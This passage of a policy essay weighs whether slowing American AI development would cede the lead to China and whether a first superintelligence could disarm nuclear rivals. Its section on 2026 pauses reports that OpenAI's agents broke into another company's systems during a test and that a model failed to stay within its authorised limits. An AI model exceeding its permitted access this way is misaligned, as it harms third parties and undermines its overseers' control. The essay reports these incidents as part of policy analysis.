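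The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of their lead American companies would lose by slowing down. This calculation is only an illustration, and neither IFP nor ChinaTalk does it. If the companies gave up half their compute, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eight-fold and their lead would shrink by about three months. Giving up three quarters would shrink the lead by 6.5 months, and giving up a tenth would shrink it by about two weeks. If the lead is now seven to nine months, American companies could give up half their compute and stay ahead.

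Other sources estimate the American advantage and lead differently. A later IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), puts the advantage at only ten-fold and the lead at eight months. It cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven more months. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), Scott Alexander says a ten-fold advantage is worth one to two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects a lead of only three to six months from five times the compute, because each country's chips are divided among many companies and uses. The last column below applies the same arithmetic to each estimate.

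| Source | American advantage in compute | Lead | Lead lost by halving American compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk | 16-fold | 13 months without distillation | 3.3 months |
| Fist and colleagues | 10-fold | 8 months, or about 15 without distillation | 2.4 or 4.5 months |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10-fold | 12 to 24 months | 3.6 to 7.2 months |
| AI Futures Project | 5-fold | 3 to 6 months | 1.3 to 2.6 months |

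At the top of this range, halving American compute would eliminate roughly the whole lead. The three-month estimate is therefore plausible but far from certain.

The effect on the American lead also depends on how the limit works. A company that may use half of a growing stock of chips falls behind once and then keeps pace, but under a fixed ceiling it would lose another 3.25 months, on IFP's relation, each time China's stock doubled. A temporary limit could therefore shorten the lead only slightly, even where a permanent ceiling would eventually eliminate it.

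The greatest uncertainty is whether the past relation will hold once AI systems do most AI research. Compute would then supply the researchers as well as the training, and whoever had more of it could pull away faster than before. In the model of such a period in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower with half the leader's compute has the research capacity the leader had six months earlier, so halving its compute sets it back nearly twice as far as IFP's relation implies. Fist and colleagues find little evidence yet of whether automation is speeding up progress. Anthropic's own tests show its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but Epoch's independent tests had shown no recent acceleration by August 2026.

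### What Chinese developers gain by following

ChinaTalk calls the follower's advantage "drafting", after the way a cyclist who rides close behind another meets less wind and can keep up with less effort. In AI, drafting covers all the ways a follower progresses faster or more cheaply because a leader is ahead. These include distillation, reading published research, hearing about methods from people who move between companies, stealing a model, and waiting for prices to fall. American laboratories pay a premium for new training data and for reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, but suppliers often sell the same material much more cheaply a few months later. A laboratory that bought this material late at a tenth of the price would get the same training result as an otherwise identical laboratory that bought it early, and would have money left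 over.

Distillation is valuable because reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. American companies now spend more than half their compute on such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. They set a model a hard problem and let it try repeatedly until it finds a solution. A follower can collect these solutions and train its own model to imitate them. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. This shows that the technique works, but DeepSeek was copying its own model, and a small model has much more to learn than one near the frontier.

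Chinese companies do try to distill American models. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee about Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September 2026 Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba alone. These figures measure how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, judges the effect of the first three campaigns to be "very mixed". Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a stronger model's outputs give a useful start in teaching a model to reason. But he thinks people have oversold the effect, and he doubts that Chinese progress would slow substantially without access to American models. Moonshot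 attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 to changes in the model's design. If the doubters are right, an American slowdown would slow China by less than ChinaTalk expects.

Copying also helps more with catching up than with overtaking. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Anson Ho, describes three ways for a laboratory with little compute to keep up. It can find better methods faster than rivals with more compute, copy their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only finding better methods could take it past the frontier, and even that does not close the gap if its rivals adopt the methods too.

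ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree that copying has limits. He forbade the company's AI division to distil any outside model. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. Another report gave a more practical reason for the ban, that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

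*Agreements Have a Clock* includes this effect in its model of a leader that has stopped. The follower copies fastest when it is far behind, because it has the most to learn. As it gets closer, copying helps less and it has to rely on its own research. A shortage of compute then slows the last part of the catch-up. China could therefore close the first few months of the gap quickly after an American stop and take much longer over the rest. Its present speed is a poor guide to how fast it would advance once it had nothing left to copy.

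### Slower development and later release

ChinaTalk compares two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government or the companies limit development itself, for instance by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. According to ChinaTalk, the United States would then lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. In the illustration above, halving compute would reduce a nine-month lead to about six months, not counting any effect on China.

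A slowdown would also give Chinese companies fewer new American models to distil and fewer new methods to read about. But they would gain ground first, because at the start they would still have seven months or more of existing American progress to absorb. Theft would become less useful in that there would not be a much stronger model to steal, but a thief who took the best American model would stay level with the slower-moving frontier for longer.

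Fist and colleagues propose a conditional slowdown. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have reason to move staff and chips to safety research or to new uses of existing models. They stress that progress under such a rule might still be much faster than it is today. American companies would keep their chips and could return to full speed, so this would hurt their lead less than a permanent loss of compute. A complete halt would hurt it far more, because China would get closer every month and would eventually pass, even if it had little or nothing left to copy.

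Under the second kind of slowdown, companies keep developing at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Suppose they add six months. Chinese companies then wait six months longer for new models to distil, and if drafting behind American models saves them about six months, their own progress may be delayed by roughly as long as customers have to wait. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap would probably stay the same and might even grow. Measurements based on release dates would miss much of this, because the strongest American models would be unreleased.

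The benefit of delaying a release depends on keeping the model secret. A delay blocks distillation because outsiders cannot query a model that isn't on sale. It does not stop a spy from copying the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or researchers from publishing or discussing how they built it. A stolen model could be six months ahead of anything on sale, so longer delays make security more important.

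Delayed release also provides a different kind of safety. It gives testers more time to find dangerous abilities before criminals can use them, and it gives companies that run essential systems more time to repair their software. But capabilities inside the laboratory grow as fast as before, so a later release date does not give developers more time to work out how to keep control of the systems they use themselves.

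### The price of safety rules and the price of chip sales

Most safety laws would slow American companies far less than either of these proposals. Alexander looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, all of which mainly require large AI companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. He put the cost of testing at about $25 million, against $25 billion to $75 billion to train a next-generation model. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1 percent of training costs. He allowed another 1 percent for future rules, such as outside audits. With these costs, an American developer that could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

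By IFP's relation, a 2 percent increase in costs would shorten the American lead by about three days. Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, but even a 10 percent increase would shorten it by only about two weeks. His figures are guesses based on conversations, and they may not capture the effect of a law that made companies wait months for approval. He was also writing before the pacing proposals of 2026, and he accepts that much stronger rules could slow American AI substantially. Still, the claim that the laws he examined would hand China the lead is very weak.

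Selling advanced chips to China could shorten the American lead far more than safety testing would. Alexander cites an IFP projection that a large relaxation of export controls would cut the American compute advantage from 10–30-fold to about two-fold. By the same relation between compute and time, going from 10-fold to two-fold would take more than seven months off the lead. He observes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, have supported chip sales. Sacks has said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts". Anyone who believes that has much better reason to worry about chip exports than about safety testing.

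Existing export controls have many gaps. China struggles to make the best chips because the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, cannot sell them there. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI compute, but only a ten-fold advantage in access to it. Washington has approved sales of some powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Smugglers bring in others, and factories in third countries may make chips for Chinese front companies. Chinese developers also rent American chips abroad, which 80,000 Hours considers the largest channel. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data, to use about 300 servers they had rented there. Sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

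A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Operators who already do so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. These sources are anonymous, and a company that wants the rule relaxed could have reason to exaggerate. Still, the example suggests that controls on rented chips could slow Chinese developers enough to offset a fair amount of American slowing.

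### Why the lead might not survive

People who oppose any slowdown can point to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Within hours it became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched coding ranking. Sacks took this as proof that the United States must not slow AI with excessive regulation. Moonshot claims that K3 is comparable to the best American models, but a joint assessment by the American and British governments put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Coding, however, is the skill that AI developers most need to automate their own research. If Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding, an average lead of seven months could overstate the American lead in that skill.

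Chinese companies have also found ways to do more with fewer chips. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee about a DeepSeek method that reduces the compute a model needs to process long texts, which Z.ai and others have adopted. Z.ai says that its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, performs like models three or four times that size. Ho replies that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect them to innovate more slowly. They can also adopt what Chinese companies publish. This is convincing as long as both countries are improving the same kind of system. If Chinese researchers found a method that needed much less compute, the calculation would become unreliable.

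China could also get more chips. To protect its own chip industry, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying the H200 after Washington approved it in January 2026, but it could reverse that decision. Domestic production may grow as well. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was improving on many measures but still faced major bottlenecks, including memory. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. These limits make it unlikely that China will overtake the United States in compute during a short slowdown, but they are weaker evidence about the 2030s.

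Defences against distillation complicate ChinaTalk's argument. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to flag attempts at distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. One of Reuters' sources said Z.ai's next flagship model is late partly for this reason. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences, and resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Developers who use Claude to write software can also train another model on the code it writes and the actions it takes, even without seeing its reasoning.

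If the defences hold, the American lead will grow, perhaps towards the 13 months that compute alone would give. But an American slowdown would then slow China less, because Chinese developers would already have stopped learning from American models. The United States would lose nearly a month of its lead for each month of a complete halt. The larger lead would matter more if the halt were short, because a country 13 months ahead could stop for six months and still be about seven ahead. During a long halt, the United States would no longer be protected by China's dependence on its models.

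Lost revenue is a further problem because American companies pay for chips partly out of sales. Anthropic's defences against distillation alone may be costing it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times. Delaying every new model by six months could cost much more if customers decided that a cheap Chinese model was good enough. DeepSeek V4 cost less than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of CAISI's seven tests. ChinaTalk counters that the money would not necessarily go to Chinese laboratories. Most of their best models are free to download, and China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. China therefore might not get rich from an American delay, but American companies could still have less to spend on their next data centres.

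### The restraint of 2026

American companies did slow parts of their work in 2026, without waiting for China. In August, after its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI again stopped training its latest models in late September, the Associated Press reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

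Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The February 2026 version dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is the race argument applied to companies, and the competitor could as easily be American as Chinese. Anthropic's pause in August shows that it will still stop some work for some weeks, but not that it would accept falling behind.

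Amodei tried to go beyond separate pauses in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators can find reasons to slow down, but their presence does not itself slow development. The essay, as quoted by Qian, also calls for keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible" to give them room to pace development. Washington and Beijing both rejected the proposal, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, and the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit".

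No published estimate of the gap links any change to these pauses. The pauses lasted weeks, while the estimates differ from one another by months, and other American companies kept working. Chinese developers were also losing access to distillation and rented chips at about the same time, so even a clear change would have been hard to explain. In late 2026 the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had just changed the index's methods, so the latest scores are a poor guide to whether the gap had grown since the summer. Tom's Hardware projects that the gap could reach nine months if defences against distillation hold Chinese models back further.

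## Would the first country with superintelligence dominate the others?

An American lead of seven to nine months would matter enormously if the United States could use it to disarm its rivals before they caught up. Otherwise the rivals would soon have superintelligence too, and the winner would have to coexist with them much as it does now. The race argument's third premise is that the winner could impose its will on every other country, including nuclear powers. To examine that premise separately, we assume for now that the winner fully controls its system and that no rival attacks before the winner finishes building it.

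### What makes an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. Under this stricter definition, a country that could dictate terms for a year but then lost its lead never had a decisive strategic advantage.

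Ordinary military superiority would fall far short of letting one country dominate the others. Mateusz points out that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed in all three wars to get the political outcome it wanted. None of those opponents had nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls a large but limited superiority "subnuclear dominance". A country might gain it through much better drones, or through a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy an enemy's critical infrastructure, and still have to fear nuclear retaliation. Only a "strategic monopoly" would remove that fear and leave rivals at the winner's mercy.

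Wealth would not be enough for dominance either. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI, wider use of it and reinvestment reinforce one another until followers can hardly catch up. But in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that wealth can achieve little against nuclear weapons. He notes that North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its superiority, has not persuaded it to stop building them.

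### How months of lead could become decades of technology

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, starting with AI systems taking over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, with its developer running 10,000 copies. Even if all this labour made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. This would not happen if the AI systems spent most of their time waiting for chips or experiments, or if new ideas became harder to find as fast as the systems improved.

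The leader would then put its superintelligent scientists to work on weapons. Aschenbrenner expects them to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of such a gap is the Gulf War of 1991, when he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Better sensors, guided bombs and early stealth aircraft were enough, so Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on exotic inventions. But it assumes that weapons research would speed up about as much as AI research, even though weapons research relies more on physical tests and new materials.

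Simple arithmetic can show how long a lead the comparison requires. Suppose both countries eventually progress at the same faster speed, but the follower gets there later. The follower then trails by

technological gap = lead on the calendar × speed of progress compared with today

| Lead on the calendar | 3 times today's speed | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 5 years | 15 years |
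| 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 2 years | 6 years | 20 years | 60 years |

If progress were ten times faster than today, or roughly a century's worth in a decade, the leader would need a lead of two to three years to gain an advantage like the one in the Gulf War. This fits Aschenbrenner's statement that a lead of "a year or two or three" could be that decisive. For a lead of eight months to give the same advantage, progress would have to be 30 to 45 times faster than today. If progress later slowed, the gap would shrink, because the follower would still be advancing quickly after the leader had slowed.

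Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could also be decisive, but for a different reason. During a rapid intelligence explosion, AI could go from roughly human-level to far superhuman in a few months. Even before the leading country had built a new army, those first superintelligences might be able to hack and shut down a rival's armed forces, threaten its leaders with small swarms of drones, or design new biological weapons. This scenario requires much less manufacturing, but it depends on a sudden jump in ability and on the rival's most important weapons being vulnerable to such attacks.

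A small lead in AI may not be enough to dominate other countries. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI progress as a long series of capability levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that at some level AI can dominate anyone who is one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that level 30 would dominate level 15 but not level 29. If so, reaching superintelligence first would be worth little by itself, and a country would have to get far ahead and stay there. They also cite evidence of diminishing returns to compute and data, which would make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. They grant that AI systems might keep finding more efficient methods, and that it is unclear how long such gains could continue.

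The Gulf War is also an awkward model for domination, because the coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. The United States removed him in 2003, again with far better technology, but then spent years fighting an insurgency. Robot soldiers might change this, since an occupier would no longer have to worry about its own casualties. But the main rivals of a country with superintelligence would have nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have in either war.

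### Could the leader disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could take this ability away from a rival. A surprise attack on the rival's nuclear forces might then start and end a great-power war within hours. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, accept that a state that could prevent its rivals from retaliating would have unrivalled power to coerce others. In an interview with Rodriguez, they treat whether AI will provide that capability as an open question.

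Fearon thinks the first country with superintelligence would not dominate the others. To dominate a rival, it would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of them afterwards, and he gives reasons to expect both attempts to fail.

A missile submarine survives because it is quiet and the ocean is large. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, and Aschenbrenner expects this to reveal even the quietest of today's submarines. But the leading country would have to put enough sensors in the water, track every submarine at once, and have a weapon close enough to each. If it had a 95 percent chance of destroying any one submarine, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all ten in a fleet would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, and a single survivor could destroy several cities.

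The rival could lower those odds with decoys. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining so many sensor readings may be computationally intractable even for quantum computers, and that decoys can make the problem harder without limit. Geist may overstate the protection this gives, because an attacker could do a lot of damage with an approximate answer. Fearon also passes on a suggestion to keep missile submarines in lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow. That would be a good defence, but building and stationing submarines there would probably take years.

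**Mobile missiles.** Some countries put nuclear missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. An AI system that watched every road by satellite might find them all, but it would have to keep track of them until a weapon arrived. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 20 kilometres in that time. Aschenbrenner suggests that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could secretly enter the rival country and sabotage the launchers. The drones would need power, communications and a way past border defences, and the leading country would have to manufacture them without the rival noticing.

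Countermeasures could come much faster here than for submarines. A government could send its launchers out of their bases, spread inflatable decoys, keep some bombers in the air and store spare warheads in deep tunnels. Commanders could also choose routes at random. Fearon points out that even a superintelligence could not predict the routes before the order went out, because it would not have the information. The order would then have to reach the trucks without the leading country intercepting it.

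**Missile defence.** Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He mentions Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent. The same rate would be less encouraging against nuclear missiles, because each of the three that got through could destroy a city. During the Cold War, the American Strategic Defense Initiative tried to build a shield against Soviet missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an impermeable shield proved unfeasible, though they also worry about AI-enabled missile defence.

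Missile defence is the least promising of the three routes to disarmament, partly because the attacker has more options than the defender. It can add warheads and decoys, use hypersonic missiles that change course, or send weapons partway around the Earth to arrive from an unexpected direction. It could also smuggle a bomb in. Fearon notes that drug smugglers get huge volumes of contraband past border guards, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking its airfields. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A shield of thousands of interceptors would take time to build and be hard to conceal, so a rival would have reason and time to prepare other ways of delivering a bomb.

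A cyberattack could avoid many of these physical problems by disabling the networks that carry launch orders. Fearon expects governments to respond by separating those networks more strictly from the outside world and using codes printed on paper. Even a successful attack would probably be temporary, so the leading country would have to follow it quickly with bombs or by overthrowing the rival government. The people who control a nuclear arsenal remain a weak point, and Fearon admits that he would have no answer to an AI system that could brainwash or blackmail them. He adds that nobody could trust their own government with such a system either, which weakens the case for racing to build it.

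His best argument applies to all these methods. A disarming attack involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole attack against the real enemy. An AI system might estimate a 99 percent chance of success, but its government could not check that estimate and would be risking its own cities by relying on it. In peacetime, few leaders would take this risk for an advantage they could do without.

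Fearon is less convincing about timing. Many of his countermeasures would take years, and he concedes that a rival's speed in adopting them would depend on its politics and organisations. If the leading country went from today's technology to a working anti-submarine system in a few months, the rival would have to rely on its old fleet. But the leader would also need time to build the sensors and drones. Under sudden pressure, the rival could also adopt a policy of launching its missiles on the first warning of an attack, which would restore deterrence quickly but make an accidental war much more likely.

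A leading country's chance of disarming a rival would also depend on the size of the rival's nuclear arsenal. The United States has more than twice as many missile submarines as China and several times as many warheads, so China might need a larger technological lead to disarm the United States than the United States would need to disarm China. The race argument relies on the fear that China would dominate the United States, which would require China to overcome the larger arsenal.

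### How long a lead would last

Superintelligence would produce designs faster than anyone could build them. Fearon points out that turning a brilliant plan for a drone swarm into a working swarm would take factories, production lines, training, and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. He therefore suspects that the country best able to reorganise its defence industry would benefit most militarily, and that this might not be the country with the best AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who looked at earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. Aschenbrenner accepts that robotics matters, but he expects AI to solve it and robots to build more robot factories. If that happened within a year, the time needed to build up industry would give other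 countries only brief protection.

While the leader was building, its rival could steal the superintelligent model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security on which only the highest level can withstand the most determined attacks by the best-resourced states. They put AI companies at level two or three in 2025 and thought it very unlikely that quick fixes could get them to level four or five within months. A rival that stole the model's weights would gain months of progress at once. It would still have less compute than the leader, so it could run fewer copies, and it would need skilled people to use and improve the model.

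China might even prefer to come second. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, describes a "fast follower" strategy in which Beijing lets the Americans reach AGI first, concentrates on espionage, and expects to put the technology to better use. This would be sensible if leads are easy to copy but disastrous if they are decisive, so Chinese leaders who adopted it would be betting that Fearon is right.

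Some researchers think an AI lead would differ from earlier technological leads. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, so the leader's advantage "can only grow". That conclusion holds only while progress does not level off and the leader keeps its models secret, since a single theft could wipe out most of the advantage.

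### What would the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, supposes that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. China then sees that AGI is possible, learns a good deal about how to build it, and starts a national emergency programme. Branwen asks people who want to race what the United States would do with its lead.

Gwern considers what the United States could do with a one-year lead. It could hack China's AI programme as heavily as possible short of nuclear war, or try to get the United Nations to ban rival systems and authorise air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could also share or license its technology to buy China off, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Unless the United States stops China by force or by agreement, China will catch up a year later. Gwern does not accept "I'll ask the AGIs"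 as an answer, because a clever adviser is of little help if the government refuses to carry out the only plans that would work.

Aschenbrenner would object that a year is long enough to go from AGI to superintelligence, and that superintelligence would open up better options. This is a fair reply to Gwern's timetable, but someone would still have to order an attack on a nuclear power, even if the method of disarming China were almost bloodless. Mateusz doubts that an American government would give that order. He also doubts that hacking would be an easy substitute. The Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, took years of preparation and a lot of intelligence about its target, and China has far more technical staff than Iran and would be expecting an attack.

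Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. He compares this to nuclear non-proliferation, an arrangement backed by American military power in which countries received help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Amodei proposed something similar in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mateusz quotes. Under his proposal, a coalition of democracies would achieve "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, until its adversaries were better off accepting the same bargain.

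The bargain might well attract countries that could never build superintelligence themselves, but the nuclear precedent is much less encouraging about major rivals. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had the bomb, and the treaty let them keep it. American pressure helped stop nuclear programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection, but failed to stop North Korea's, which had no such dependence. China doesn't depend on American protection either, and it would be much harder to isolate than North Korea. It might accept limits that applied equally to the United States, but that would be a mutual agreement, and a long American lead would be useful but perhaps not necessary for reaching one.

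**A lead that grows by itself.** Another reply is that China would never catch up, because the leader's growth would keep accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, by Tom Davidson, explores how this could give a country a decisive advantage without any aggression. Two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But growth might speed up for a time after AGI, and a leader that entered this period first would then keep pulling away and could end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output.

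If two economies start at the same size and one follows the other's growth path a year later, the leader's advantage depends on how fast output grows. At 30 percent a year, the leader's economy will be 30 percent larger, which is an advantage but hardly dominance. If output triples every year, it will be three times as large. To produce 99 percent of their combined output, the leader would need an economy 99 times as large as the other, so output would have to grow about a hundredfold in one year. Aschenbrenner himself forecasts growth in the tens of percent a year. At that rate, a one-year lead would leave the leader far short of that share, unless it also stopped the other country from following.

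Davidson agrees in the Forethought newsletter that a country could outgrow the world only if it worked hard at it, and he thinks keeping its technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. A commenter disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, arguing that leaks and espionage happen at human speed and so could not keep up with a country progressing 100 times faster than normal. This argument is persuasive for methods that pass gradually from person to person, but less so for stolen model weights, because a thief who copies them gets the results of all that fast research at once.

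Even if one country came to dominate the world economy, its rival would still have nuclear weapons. A rival with 1 percent of world output could still deter an invasion, as North Korea does with much less. It could not stop the leading country from setting the terms of trade or deciding who got new medicines and machines, which many people would call domination. But that economic power would not let the leading country overthrow the rival's government or shut down its AI programme by force.

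**A lead as protection.** The best reply to Gwern's question is that the United States might want to be first only so that China could not be alone with superintelligence. An American government could then do nothing with its lead, watch China catch up, and count the result as a success, because Gwern's parity would be the goal. But the United States could also reach parity from slightly behind, provided it caught up before China gained a decisive advantage. How far behind it could safely be depends on how fast China could use a lead to disarm it, and if Fearon is right, the margin is wide. Someone who wants only protection therefore has a reason to stay close to the front, but much less reason to insist on being first at any risk.

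### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has already won one race for a revolutionary weapon. From July 1945 to August 1949, it was the only country with atomic bombs, and it used two of them in war. Yet it did not disarm the Soviet Union or prevent it from building a bomb.

Some people did recommend force. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an immediate nuclear attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. Gwern says that von Neumann's plan could in theory have preserved American supremacy but was never going to happen. The United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control. It would have given up its own bombs only once the system was working, and the Soviet Union refused. While the United States was the only country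 with nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union helped communists take power in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

The American nuclear lead was also shorter than Americans expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested its first one the next month. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had given Soviet intelligence detailed information about the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet device closely copied. A country that plans to use its lead in a particular year needs to know that the lead will last until then.

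This counts heavily against the idea that winning leads naturally to domination. But people who believe AI would give a decisive advantage can point to three differences. The United States had few atomic bombs during its monopoly, only about nine in mid-1946 and roughly 170 three years later. Its aircraft would have had to fight their way to targets across a huge country, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. Finally, superintelligence would help scientists invent the next weapon, which the atomic bomb did not do.

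The first two differences suggest that the American monopoly never amounted to a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense, so it is weaker evidence of what a government with such an advantage would do. American leaders refrained from a war that would have killed millions of people and that they might not have won decisively. They would be much more tempted to attack if superintelligence let them disable a rival's nuclear weapons with few deaths. The monopoly therefore gives good reason to doubt that an American government would start a terrible war to preserve its lead, but much less reason to expect restraint if that government thought an attack would succeed and kill few people.

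Mateusz adds two later cases. The United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s, as the Soviet arsenal grew, or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, when North Korea was close to getting a bomb. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. In each case the rival got or kept its bomb. Race supporters who expect a different decision next time should explain why. The only answer these cases don't weaken is that an attack would have almost no downside for the attacker.

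### Where the two sides disagree

Aschenbrenner and Fearon could agree on most of the facts and still reach opposite conclusions, because they assume AI will speed up research by different amounts. If AI that improves itself makes research 50 times faster, and the leader is a year ahead, the rival faces weapons that would otherwise have been half a century away. If research becomes only three times faster, a year's lead gives about the same advantage as an ordinary head start in a new fighter aircraft. A longer lead can make up for slower progress, but it also gives the rival more time to steal the technology and disperse its own weapons. Nobody knows yet how much faster research will become, but developers could learn something about it by measuring how much each generation of AI shortens the work on the next one, and how soon these gains reach physical engineering.

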